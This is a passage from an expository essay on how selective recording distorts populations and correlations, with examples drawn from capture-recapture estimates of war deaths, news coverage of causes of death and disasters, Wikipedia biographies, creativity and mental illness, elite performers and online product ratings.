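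λ is hard to tell apart from the traits used to calculate it. A trait that affects recording but not income moves λ independently. Without such a trait, only the curvature of λ separates the correction from the ordinary effects of the traits, and λ is almost straight when recording is rare. At cutoffs of one, two and three standard deviations, which 16%, 2.3% and 0.13% of people pass, λ is 1.53, 2.37 and 3.28, rising by nearly equal steps of 0.85 and 0.91. For a very selective record, the correction therefore depends heavily on the noise being exactly normal. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise attribute the method's success to its assumptions of linearity and normality.

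A population is easier to recover when its record is truncated at a known cutoff. Suppose an army keeps the heights of all recruits who are at least 165 cm tall and discards the rest. If heights follow a normal curve, the part above 165 cm determines the whole curve, including the share of recruits below the cutoff. This inference depends on assuming a normal curve, because a population with the same recruits above the cutoff but an unusual number of very short ones would leave identical records.

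*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for recovering a treatment's average effect in the full population from selected data. Any two candidate populations with different effects must produce different selected data. The condition holds for strict cutoffs if the data follow a family of smooth curves that includes the normal. It also holds for several common distributions if every case has some minimum chance of being recorded, even when the outcome affects that chance. With normal curves, for example, a minimum chance is enough because two different curves differ by an ever larger factor far from the center, whereas chances of being recorded between 1% and 100% can distort relative frequencies by a factor of at most 100.

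The result also requires that there be no hidden confounders, and it is hard to apply in practice. Qiu and colleagues tested their method on real data about diabetes and body mass index from 10,000 people, with a simulated outcome so that they knew the right answer. The method reduced the bias substantially but did not remove it, even though they had designed the outcome to satisfy their conditions. There is also no equivalent for a yes/no outcome such as prospering, because it has no tail to extrapolate from.

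### Overlapping lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists of the same population can be used to estimate how many people are on neither. Suppose one list has 1,000 names, another has 800, and 200 names are on both. The first list then contains a quarter of the people on the second. If the lists are independent, it also contains about a quarter of the whole population, which gives an estimate of 4,000 people, 2,400 of them on neither list. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by catching them twice.

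This estimate depends on the assumption that the two lists are independent. If the odds ratio between them is 2 instead of 1, the number of people on neither list is 4,800 and the population is 6,400. Researchers can't tell from the two lists which odds ratio is right, because calculating it requires the number of people missing from both. A third list lets them estimate how pairs of lists are related, but they must still make an assumption about the people on none of the three. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that models that fit the observed lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. It recommends giving no estimate if no suitable assumption is available.

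Researchers often use the method for deaths in war. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, compared hospital lists from the Palestinian Ministry of Health, an online survey by the ministry, and obituaries on social media. They estimated that 64,260 people died of injuries between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877. The press release in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported* describes the estimate as 41% higher than the ministry's count. The estimate is 70% higher, and 41% is the share of estimated deaths missing from the count.

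Two of the three lists came from the same ministry, which makes independence doubtful. If families used the survey mainly to report deaths that hospitals had missed, the overlap would be too small and a simple two-list estimate would be too high. If the same deaths tended to reach both lists, the estimate would be too low. The researchers must also match names correctly, and every death must have had some chance of being listed. A study of protest deaths, *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, warns that none of its lists may have covered smaller towns and outlying regions.

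Overlapping lists can also correct a distorted relationship between traits, if researchers know enough about each person listed. Lists of people killed or disappeared in Peru between 1980 and 2000 contained 24,692 names. A 2003 estimate put the total at about 69,000, most of them victims of the Shining Path guerrillas. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) found that the lists covered different groups of people, so it assumed the lists were independent only among victims with similar recorded traits. It attributed more killings to the Shining Path and more disappearances to the state. But it attributed more victims to unidentified perpetrators than to either, so it remains unclear who was most responsible.

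### What a text corpus provides

A text corpus meets few of these conditions. A survey researcher often knows who failed to answer, and the method in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) depends on this information. It requires a record of whether each case was selected, but outcomes only for the selected cases. A collection of biographies doesn't list the painters it leaves out. A historian could sometimes identify them by matching the biographies to a census list, but a text predictor trained on the biographies has data only on the people someone wrote about.

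If a census gives the number of people missing from the record, we can bound how common a trait is in the whole population, but the bounds will usually be too wide to help. If one person in a thousand has a biography, the range for any yes/no trait is 99.9 percentage points wide. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between sources to estimate the population's size, but encyclopedia editors read newspapers and newspapers copy one another, so someone in one source is more likely to be in another. An estimate that ignored this would be too low.

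The recording rule is also unknown, and it changes with the genre. A court report, an obituary and a society column select people for different reasons. These differences could be useful, because real relationships between traits might stay the same while the selection changes. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, show how to use them to tell selection from confounding. When a hidden common cause changes between settings, only the variables it affects directly should behave differently, given their own causes. When the recording rule changes, all the variables that directly or indirectly affect whether someone is recorded shift together.

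Their algorithm correctly classified both kinds of bias in data on cell signaling, where experimenters can intervene on one thing at a time. It needs a causal graph of the measured variables as input, and it requires that changes between settings be rare and independent of one another. Genres fit that second requirement poorly, because obituaries and court reports differ in subjects, authors and vocabulary all at once. Even when the method works, it identifies selection bias but does not recover the population.

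A large training corpus often contains census reports, labor statistics and death registers, which describe populations that include people with no biographies. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) also names census data as an outside source. In principle, a model trained on both these records and biographies has some of the outside information that the theorems require.

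How much this helps depends on the table. A count of painters by income gives the base rate needed when recording depends only on prosperity. Separate counts of each trait can't recover the relationship between them when both affect recording, as the example of the reweighted painters showed. A table that counts people by both traits together gives the relationship directly, so the biographies aren't needed. Statistical offices publish such tables for age, sex, occupation and region, but they have never counted people by skill and connections.

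## News coverage compared with counts of events

Statistical offices count deaths and disasters, but they don't count people by skill and connections. News about deaths and disasters is therefore one of the few parts of the record that researchers can check against a nearly complete list of what happened.

### What Americans die from and what they read about

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It includes the 12 leading causes, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which get a lot of attention. These 15 causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. The death counts come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, except for the 16 terrorism deaths, which come from the Global Terrorism Index.

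To measure coverage, the researchers searched Media Cloud, a database of online news, for words connected with each cause of death. The methodology document, also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), lists the searches. The researchers counted an article only if it mentioned the cause more than once, because single mentions often come from obituaries and interviews. They then compared each cause's share of the deaths with its share of the articles.

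Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths and 2.8% of the coverage, so a death by homicide received roughly 450 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease. Coverage of accidents was nearly proportional, with 7.8% of the deaths and 9.7% of the coverage. The three outlets differed much less from one another than from the death statistics, so reading across the political spectrum would not have corrected the imbalance.

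Acisu reran the searches in several ways. Counting single mentions mainly increased COVID-19's share. A collection of over 200 American news sources had more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism, but the overall pattern was similar. Coverage didn't match global causes of death either, and malaria and tuberculosis received almost none. Three days after publication, the researchers corrected a double count of overdoses, which changed the results only slightly.

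The terrorism figure is the least reliable because it is based on only 16 deaths. With 32 deaths, it would have been half as large. The published searches also have no filter for place, and Acisu says that articles about terrorism in conflicts count. An article about an attack abroad therefore adds to the coverage, but the attack's victims are not among the 16 deaths. The homicide search has a similar problem, because it includes words such as "assault", "shooting" and "killing", which also appear in articles about non-fatal crimes and wars.

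The finding about heart disease and cancer is much more reliable. If the other counts are right, coverage of these two diseases would match their share of deaths only if the searches had missed about 16 of every 17 articles on them.

*Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) ranked underlying causes of death, such as smoking and poor diet, by deaths and by media coverage. The two rankings were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.02). Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but had the least coverage, about 169,000 mentions a year. Motor vehicles caused under 1% of deaths and had about 982,000 mentions.

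### Coverage does not follow changes in deaths

Readers could still see trends if the exaggeration were constant. If newspapers always published one article for every three homicides, the number of articles would rise and fall with the number of homicides.

In *Death in the news*, a 2025 paper, the communication researcher Calvin Isch compared news coverage of 14 risks with monthly American death counts from 1999 to 2020. He searched 823,406 articles, according to Gardiner and Allan in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, about one for every three homicide deaths, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Across all 14 risks, changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Coverage and deaths followed similar trends for Alzheimer's disease but not for cancer.

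This may be partly because deaths from many chronic diseases change little from month to month, so there is little change to report. Even so, a rise in coverage isn't a reliable sign of a rise in deaths. In 23 of the 27 Gallup surveys since 1993 that Our World in Data cites, most Americans said that crime had increased over the previous year, although crime fell a great deal over the period. We would expect this if people judged the trend from the news, but it doesn't show that they did.

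Isch also labeled the remedies mentioned in 1,540 articles. Articles about homicide and other sensational risks often discussed policies, while those about chronic illness emphasized what individuals could do. A reader might conclude that policy does little for chronic illness. There is no official count of which remedies work, as there is for deaths, so it is harder to tell how much of this association comes from journalists' choices.

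### How many deaths it takes to get on the news

A false correlation can arise when two traits of an event both affect coverage. A review of suicide reporting, *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, cites an Australian study in which about 1% of suicides reached the media. Older people made up 20% of the reported cases but 13% of all cases, and the media also overreported certain methods. Age and method could therefore be related differently in the news than among all suicides. Whether they are can't be determined from these percentages alone, because it depends on how age and method combine to affect coverage. Chinese newspapers had the opposite age bias, overreporting suicides by people under 25 and underreporting those by people over 60.

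In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They counted a disaster as covered if an evening news broadcast on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN mentioned both the country and the type of disaster from two days before it began to 40 days after. About 10% were covered. They also estimated how many people would have to die in each type of disaster for it to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption, if the country, date and number of people otherwise affected were the same.

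| Type of disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed per volcano death |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

A disaster's chance of news coverage also depended on where it happened. For every death in a European disaster, 3 people had to die in South or Central America, 43 in Asia, 45 in Africa and 91 in the Pacific for the same chance of coverage.

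The order of the disaster types is more reliable than the largest ratios. Deaths had a fairly weak effect on coverage. The ratios imply that ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points. Closing the 64-point gap between volcanoes and food shortages takes between four and five tenfold increases in deaths, so a small error in the gap becomes a large error in the ratio. The data included only 38 food shortages, and moving their estimate by one standard error would multiply or divide the ratio of 38,920 by about five. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 40,000 for droughts, but its results give that figure for food shortages.

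The disaster database also has its own rule for inclusion. It includes an event if at least 10 people died, at least 100 were affected, a government declared an emergency, or someone called for international help. Because meeting any one of these criteria is enough, the rule could itself create a negative correlation between the numbers of dead and affected. Both numbers were available for only 2,926 of the 5,212 disasters. Relief workers collect some of these data, so a disaster that received no relief may be less well documented.

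### Distant disasters look deadlier

Suppose there are 1,000 disasters in countries the audience feels close to and 1,000 in countries it feels distant from. In each group, 20% are deadly and the rest are mild. A disaster's chance of coverage is 20 percentage points lower if it is in a distant country and 15 points higher if it is deadly. These two effects are invented, but they are close to Eisensee and Strömberg's estimates for Africa compared with Europe and for a tenfold increase in deaths, respectively.

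| | Disasters | Chance of coverage | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, deadly | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Close, mild | 800 | 25% | 200 |
| Distant, deadly | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Distant, mild | 800 | 5% | 40 |

In the news, 50% of the distant disasters are deadly, compared with 29% of the close ones (80 of 280). The odds ratio between distance and deadliness is 2.5 in the news but 1 among all disasters, because the news leaves out most of the mild disasters in distant countries. A viewer who doesn't know this might blame poor building standards or slow rescue services, which may be real problems in some countries but play no part in this example.

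Like Eisensee and Strömberg's equation, the example assumes that the two effects add. If they multiplied, there would be no false correlation, and newer evidence does not rule this out. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) matched 3,769 disasters since 2016 with articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage of a country rose by an average of 7.4% in the three days after an earthquake there and 1.3% after a storm, with no reliable increase after floods or droughts. The increase was substantially larger for disasters with more than 20 deaths. But deaths had a stronger effect when the affected country and the news source's country had close social ties, so the effects seem closer to multiplying, which would weaken the false correlation. However, the study measured the amount of news about a country, not whether a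 particular disaster got any coverage.

In the University of Bonn preprint *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), Fetzer says that personal ties between countries explained news coverage and geographical proximity did not. One measure of those ties is the number of Facebook friendships between two countries. In the preprint's predictions for German media, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh got about as much coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. For Indian media, 45 deaths in Bangladesh were equivalent to 100 in Italy or Mexico. The predictions are rough, since the model explained only about 19% of the variation in coverage, but they suggest that the record's errors depend on who wrote it. If media covered only storms above a minimum death toll, and that minimum varied by country in this way, storms in Bangladesh would seem deadlier than Italian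 ones to a German reader and less deadly to an Indian one.

Disasters during the Olympics were about five percentage points less likely to appear on American television, because the Games took up time in the broadcasts. Eisensee and Strömberg found no sign that disasters at those times were more or less severe. Suppose that networks ordinarily cover 10% of mild disasters and 20% of deadly ones, and that during the Games they cover 5% and 15%. The odds that a covered disaster is deadly are then 1.5 times as high during the Games. A model trained only on the news stories could learn this spurious association between the Olympics and deadly disasters as easily as a real one.

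Coverage can also affect what happens afterwards. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that for disasters that would make the news only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of American relief by about 68 percentage points, with a standard error of about 25. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. A link between coverage and relief in the record is therefore partly causal, and treating all of it as selection bias would be a mistake.

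### What people believe about causes of death

People misjudge how common different causes of death are in some of the same ways that the news misrepresents them. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about 41 causes of death. Some participants saw pairs of causes and chose the more common one. Others estimated how many people each cause killed in a year, after learning the true number for one of them, such as 50,000 for motor vehicle accidents. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave very different estimates for causes that were about equally common. On average, they thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which actually killed about 15 times as many.

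*Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) compared people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur with reports in two local newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides. The correlation between coverage and people's estimates was about 0.7. Combs and Slovic did not take this as proof that newspapers caused the errors in the estimates, since editors may also print what the public already cares about.

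People can overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones even without the influence of news coverage. Someone who only vaguely knows that one cause kills 100 people a year and another kills 100,000 might guess 1,000 and 30,000, because a cautious guess stays near the middle. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, a British study, found that people underestimated deaths from cancer and cardiovascular disease and overestimated deaths from injuries, infections, and drugs and alcohol. The study suggests media coverage as a possible explanation, but cautious guessing would produce the same pattern. Better evidence for the media's influence would be that people give higher estimates for causes that get more coverage than other, equally common causes.

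Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four explanations of how people decide which of two risks kills more. Two fit best, about equally well. In one, people recall cases among their family, friends and acquaintances. In the other, they have a rough sense of the true frequencies, pulled towards the average. Neither explanation requires people to have learned the numbers from the news.

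Still, deaths among acquaintances are a poor explanation for overestimates of homicide. At the 2023 rates, someone who knew of 50 typical deaths would expect about 11 to be from heart disease and fewer than one from homicide. Most people would know of no homicides and would underestimate them if they relied on acquaintances alone. News coverage is a more plausible explanation for the overestimates, whereas personal experience may matter more for common diseases. Researchers have not settled which sources matter most. *The Relationship Between Perceived Uncontrollable Mortality Risk and Health Effort* leaves open whether family medical history or local violent crime has more influence on how people see their own risk of death.

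### What surveys of news habits can show

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were highly concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 19% of those who sometimes got it and 10% of those who rarely did. Our World in Data cites the survey as evidence that skewed coverage matters.

This shows that crime news and worry go together, but not which causes which. Worried people may seek out crime news. Living in a dangerous neighborhood may also be a common cause of both following the news and worrying. Comparing people from the same neighborhood would help with the second problem but not the first. Concern also differs from a frequency estimate, since a person can fear being murdered while correctly believing it is very unlikely.

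Researchers could run an experiment that varies how much crime news people see, then ask them how common crimes are. They could also use days when other events crowd crime out of the news, as Eisensee and Strömberg did with disasters during the Olympics. If people's estimates of crime fell after such days while crime itself did not, coverage would be the likely reason.

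## Who gets a biography, and what biographies then seem to show

A disaster database can include disasters that television ignored, but no register lists everyone who might have had a biography. Researchers who suspect that biographies are a biased sample therefore usually have to work from the biographies that exist. They most often study Wikipedia. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) reports that the English edition had more than 1.5 million biographies, fewer than 19% of them about women.

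### How an entry comes to exist and survive

Under Wikipedia's notability rule, a person qualifies for an article, roughly speaking, if reliable, independent sources have covered them in some depth. Newspapers, books and journals count, but a personal website or an employer's press release does not. Some occupations have their own criteria. An academic, for example, can qualify through influential research even if no newspaper has profiled her.

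A person gets a biography only if someone has already written about them elsewhere, a volunteer wants to write the article, and the article isn't deleted. Even if editors treat everyone alike, who gets a biography still depends on whom earlier journalists and historians chose to write about.

Any Wikipedia editor can nominate an article for deletion. Others then debate for about a week whether the subject is notable, and a volunteer closes the debate by judging the arguments rather than counting votes. The article may be kept, deleted or merged into another. These debates don't cover every excluded subject, because editors delete some articles by quicker procedures and reject some drafts before they become articles. In May 2018 a reviewer declined a draft about the physicist Donna Strickland, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, because its references did not show that she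 was notable.

### Whether women face a higher bar

Tripodi compared women's share of existing biographies with their share of deletion nominations. Women's share of biographies rose from 16.83% in 2017 to 18.25% in 2020, while their share of nominations was reliably above 25%, as Hickey reports in *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*. Their share of nominations reached 41% in April 2017. If women have 18% of the biographies and 25% of the nominations, a woman's biography is about 1.5 times as likely to be nominated for deletion as a man's.

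Editors kept about 25% of the women's biographies that went to a debate, compared with 17% of the men's. Tripodi takes this as a sign that nominators more often challenged biographies of women who met the standard. The debates corrected only some of the imbalance, since on these figures a woman's biography was still about 1.4 times as likely as a man's to be nominated for deletion and not kept.

The nomination figures may also reflect the age of the articles, because editors often nominate articles for deletion soon after they are created, and women's biographies are newer on average. If the total number of biographies grew by a fifth between 2017 and 2020, women's biographies must have made up about 25% of the net additions to raise their share as much as they did. That is close to their usual share of the nominations, so a general suspicion of new articles might explain much of the gap.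 It doesn't as easily explain why editors kept more of the women's biographies, although volunteers who campaign for better coverage of women may defend those articles.

In *Notable enough?*, Martini (2024) analyzed deletion nominations, discussions and decisions on German Wikipedia from 2020. Editors questioned women's biographies more often than men's but did not delete them more often, and the discussions about women were more controversial. Neither a shortage of outside sources nor a few misogynistic users seemed to explain the extra questioning.

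Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023), in *“Too Soon” to Count?*, studied race as well as gender in English Wikipedia's deletion debates and concluded that editors were less likely to consider someone notable if that person was not a white man. XOR'easter and Bayer (2023), in *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, questioned whether the paper had shown this.

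Another approach is to compare the women and men who have articles. If editors hold women to a higher standard, the women with articles should be more notable than the men, just as provincial painters looked better than painters from the capital when critics wrote about only the very best provincial painters. Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, tested this on 590,741 biographies with a known birth date. They measured notability by how many language editions had an article on the person and how often people searched for the name. The women were more notable on average, which Wagner and colleagues interpret as a subtle glass ceiling. Huq and Ciampaglia (2025), in *Survival of the Notable*, also think editors may have unintentionally set a stricter threshold for women.

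However, a higher average notability among women with articles doesn't prove that editors hold women to a higher standard. Suppose Wikipedia accepts every member of parliament and every film star in a country with 900 male members of parliament, 100 female ones, and 100 film stars of each sex. Half of the women with articles are then film stars, compared with a tenth of the men. Film stars have articles in more languages than backbench politicians, so the women look more notable on average because fewer of them got into parliament, even though editors treated everyone alike.

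Starting from a list of people that doesn't depend on Wikipedia gives stronger evidence of unequal treatment than comparing only people who already have articles. *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?* (2019), by Adams, Brückner and Naslund, compared American sociologists with and without articles. Differences in rank, length of career, citations and departmental reputation explained only part of the gap between women and men in who had an article. Unless researchers also count each sociologist's press coverage, they can't distinguish unequal treatment by Wikipedia's editors from unequal treatment by the journalists those editors rely on.

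### What a database of notable people can show

The film stars also illustrate a false correlation. In the imaginary country, men and women are equally likely to be film stars, but among the people in its encyclopedia, women are much more likely than men to be film stars.

Sex and birth date are correlated in the same way in real biographies. In the data that Wagner and colleagues used, women made up 7.8% of the 134,306 people born before 1900 and 16.8% of the 456,435 born later. So 88% of the women are in the later group, compared with 75% of the men, and the odds ratio between being female and being born later is about 2.4. Among all the people who have ever lived, it must be close to 1, because the ratio of girls to boys at birth changes very little over time. Few other correlations in biographies have a population value known this well, so this is an unusually clear case of a correlation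 that the recording rule created.

Universities, parliaments and professions kept women out for centuries, and earlier writers paid less attention to the women who got in. The odds ratio combines these effects with any bias Wikipedia's editors added, so it doesn't establish that the editors are responsible for the disparity.

*A Cross-Verified Database of Notable People* (Laouenan and colleagues, 2022) combines several language editions of Wikipedia with Wikidata, its companion database of structured facts. It covers 2.29 million people, about one in 43,000 of everyone who has ever lived. A third of the people in the database have no article in English, so a historian can check whether a correlation in English Wikipedia also holds among people covered only in other editions.

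She can also raise the notability threshold. *Pantheon 1.0* (Yu and colleagues, 2016) includes only the 11,341 people with articles in more than 25 languages. If a correlation changes sharply between the two databases, it depends on how famous people had to be to be included, and she shouldn't apply it to people who aren't famous. A correlation that stays the same is less informative, because in the earlier cutoff calculations the false correlation barely changed between a record of the top 5% and one of the top 1%. Errors in the data can also look like a threshold effect, since Laouenan and colleagues found few errors for the best-documented people but many more for obscure ones.

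Popes in a database of notable people live much longer than rock musicians, partly because cardinals rarely elect a young man. A life table from outside the database is sometimes enough to correct for this kind of bias. If a pope took office at 65, the table gives the average remaining years for other men of his time who had already reached 65, which is the fair comparison. The database can't supply that figure itself, because people rarely get an article just for reaching 65.

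### Creativity and mental illness

Biographies have contributed a good deal to the idea that genius is close to madness. For *The Price of Greatness* (1995), the psychiatrist Arnold Ludwig studied about 1,000 people whose biographies the *New York Times Book Review* reviewed between 1960 and 1990. About 87% of the poets had suffered from a mental disorder at some point, compared with 28% of the natural scientists.

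People entered this sample only if someone wrote their biography and someone then reviewed it, and a troubled life makes a more dramatic book. A breakdown may be the reason a minor poet gets a biography, but a great poet gets one anyway. This would make illness too common in the sample and create a negative correlation between illness and greatness, because the minor poets would be there mainly for their breakdowns. Part of the gap between poets and scientists could arise similarly if scientists' biographers write mostly about the science and poets' biographers write mostly about the private life.

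In *More Method in the Mad-Genius Controversy* (2014), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied 204 famous creators. Among writers and artists, the more eminent had more signs of mental illness. Among scientists, composers and thinkers, illness rose with eminence up to a point and then fell. If either greatness or a breakdown were enough to earn a biography, we'd expect the more eminent writers and artists to have fewer signs of illness. But biographers search the lives of the most famous more thoroughly, and may find illnesses that nobody looked for in lesser figures.

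In *The Mad-Genius Paradox* (2014), Simonton argues that creative people can be mentally healthier than the general population even if the greatest creators are less healthy. He relies on Lotka's law, under which the number of people who produce *n* works in a field is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². Most creators therefore produce very little, and the greatest are too few to affect the average much. The illness rates below are invented, but the numbers of creators follow the law.

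| Works produced | Creators | Rate of mental illness | Number ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 9,360 | 15% | 1,404 |
| 10 to 99 | 580 | 30% | 174 |
| 100 or more | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Total | 10,000 | 16% | 1,614 |

If 20% of the general population is ill, creators as a whole are healthier than other people, while the most productive are three times as likely to be ill. A biographer who studies only the 60 most productive creators would get their rate of illness right but be wrong about creative people in general. The two statements concern different groups, so no collider bias is involved.

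Population registers can partly test whether the apparent link between creativity and mental illness comes from who gets a biography. *Mental Illness, Suicide and Creativity* (Kyaga and colleagues, 2013) used Swedish records of about 1.2 million psychiatric patients and their relatives. People in creative professions were no more likely than controls to have the disorders it examined, except for bipolar disorder. Authors, however, had higher rates of several illnesses, including schizophrenia and depression, and of suicide. People didn't need a biography to appear in these records, so biographers' preference for troubled lives can't explain the result for authors.

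The registers identify authors by occupation, so they don't show whether mental illness is more common among the eminent ones. To find out, researchers could link the medical records of every published author in a country to the number of books each wrote and the prizes each won. If the illness rate still rose with eminence, the pattern among famous writers would not be an artifact of who gets a biography. The researchers should count only diagnoses from before an author became successful, because fame can cause distress and also give an author the money to see a psychiatrist.

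### Early success among elite performers

A newer dispute concerns people at the top of sport, science, music and chess. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, combined 19 datasets on 34,839 adult top performers. It reports that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. It also reports that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest peak had performed worse than their rivals when young, and had typically practiced their own discipline less and other disciplines more. The review concludes that early top performance is not a sensible criterion for selecting young people who could become world-class.

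The first finding is compatible with a very strong link between early and later success. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not done so as juniors. The review also gives an odds ratio of about 49 between reaching international junior and senior championships. The following table fits all three figures, though the number of athletes is invented.

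| | Adult internationals | Not adult internationals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior internationals | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Other young athletes | 463 | 104,537 | 105,000 |

Of the 1,463 people who succeeded at either age, only 180 succeeded at both, and the other 88% succeeded at just one. Yet a junior international had an 18% chance of adult success, compared with 0.4% for anyone else. An academy with 1,000 places would get 180 future internationals by taking all the junior internationals, and about four by choosing at random from everyone else. Taking the junior internationals would still miss most future internationals, but to do better the academy would need another way to recognize them.

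The overlap measure can also make two groups look different when one perfectly predicts the other. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. Even if all of those children had become top earners, the figure would still have been 80%, because the group of top earners is five times as large.

The second, more surprising finding is that the top performers had, on average, been behind the next best early on. Chess players who had ranked in the world's top three were rated an average of 48 points higher at their peak than players who had ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14. Before the award, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had started out with less cited work than 1,595 nominees who never won. World-class athletes had also been behind national-class athletes in their teens.

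Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether this was conditioning on a collider, and noted that short players do well in the NBA. A short man gets into the league only if he is exceptionally skilled, so the short players there may be as good as the tall ones even though height helps. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a more detailed objection from the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that selecting the elite reverses the relationship.

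Whether selection can make a positive correlation negative depends on what gets someone into the sample. Suppose early and adult performance follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Among the top 1% by adult performance alone, the correlation falls to about 0.18 but stays positive. Among the top 1% by the sum of early and adult performance, it becomes −0.55. Nivard simulated selection on both. Güllich and colleagues considered whether the limited range of performance among elites could explain their results, and replied that this would not fit a negative relationship. They are right about selection on adult performance alone, but their reply doesn't cover selection on both.

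The objection therefore applies better to some of the data than to others. Chess players were included because of their adult rankings, so collider bias is a poor explanation for the difference in their ratings at 14. Chance is a better explanation, since one group had only 15 players and the other had 9. Scientists may be nominated for brilliant early work even if they never match it later, so early success may affect who becomes a nominee. Among athletes, early success can bring the coaching and funding that keep someone in a sport, while a slow starter may give up unless she improves dramatically. The national-class group would then contain too few slow starters.

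A preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, supports the objection with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the relationship between early predictors and later success, and that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection could therefore in principle produce the whole pattern in the 19 datasets, but it is still uncertain how much of the pattern it accounts for.

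To find out, researchers could follow every child who joins a chess federation or a sport, including those who quit, and calculate the chance of becoming world-class at each level of early performance. If the chance keeps rising up to the best juniors, the reversal comes from comparing only people who became world-class. If it peaks below them, the best juniors really are less likely to become world-class than the children just behind them.

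To test the advice to practice several disciplines, youth academies could randomly assign some entrants to train in a second sport, then track every entrant into adulthood, including those who drop out. The assignment needs to be random because children who play three sports may otherwise differ from specialists in talent, health or family income.

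## Reviews, complaints and side-effect reports from people who chose to write

Customers and patients decide for themselves whether to write about a product or a drug, whereas biographers choose whose lives to write about. Researchers can therefore ask the people who stayed silent, which they can't do with forgotten painters.

### Who buys and who writes

On many shopping sites, star ratings form a rough J shape, with a small peak at one star, few ratings in the middle and a tall peak at five. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, found this pattern on Amazon in 2005, when 78% of book ratings and 73% of DVD ratings were four or five stars. Products with more than 2,000 reviews had the same pattern, so a shortage of reviews doesn't explain it. Products that averaged three stars also had many very high and very low ratings, so a three-star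 average often meant that people disagreed, not that they found the product mediocre.

Hu and colleagues attribute the distribution of product ratings to two kinds of selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which raises the average rating. Buyers who are delighted or angry are also more likely to write a review than those who are indifferent, which leaves few ratings in the middle.

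Researchers gave a music CD to 66 students and asked them all to rate it, and 60 did. The students' average was 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 on Amazon. Only about 10% of the students gave it one or five stars, compared with over 60% of Amazon's reviewers. Students who felt more strongly about the CD also said they were more willing to post a review. But the experiment covers a single CD and can't separate the effect of who buys it from the effect of who chooses to review it, because the students hadn't bought the CD and may have had different tastes from people who would.

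The two kinds of selection can also cancel out. In a model by Hu and colleagues, opinions of a product follow a normal curve, people buy if their opinion is above some level, and buyers stay silent if their opinion falls in a middle band. Suppose the buying threshold is 1 standard deviation below the average opinion, and the silent band runs from 0.38 standard deviations below the average to 1.5 above it. Nobody with an average opinion then writes a review, but the average review still equals the average opinion of the whole population.

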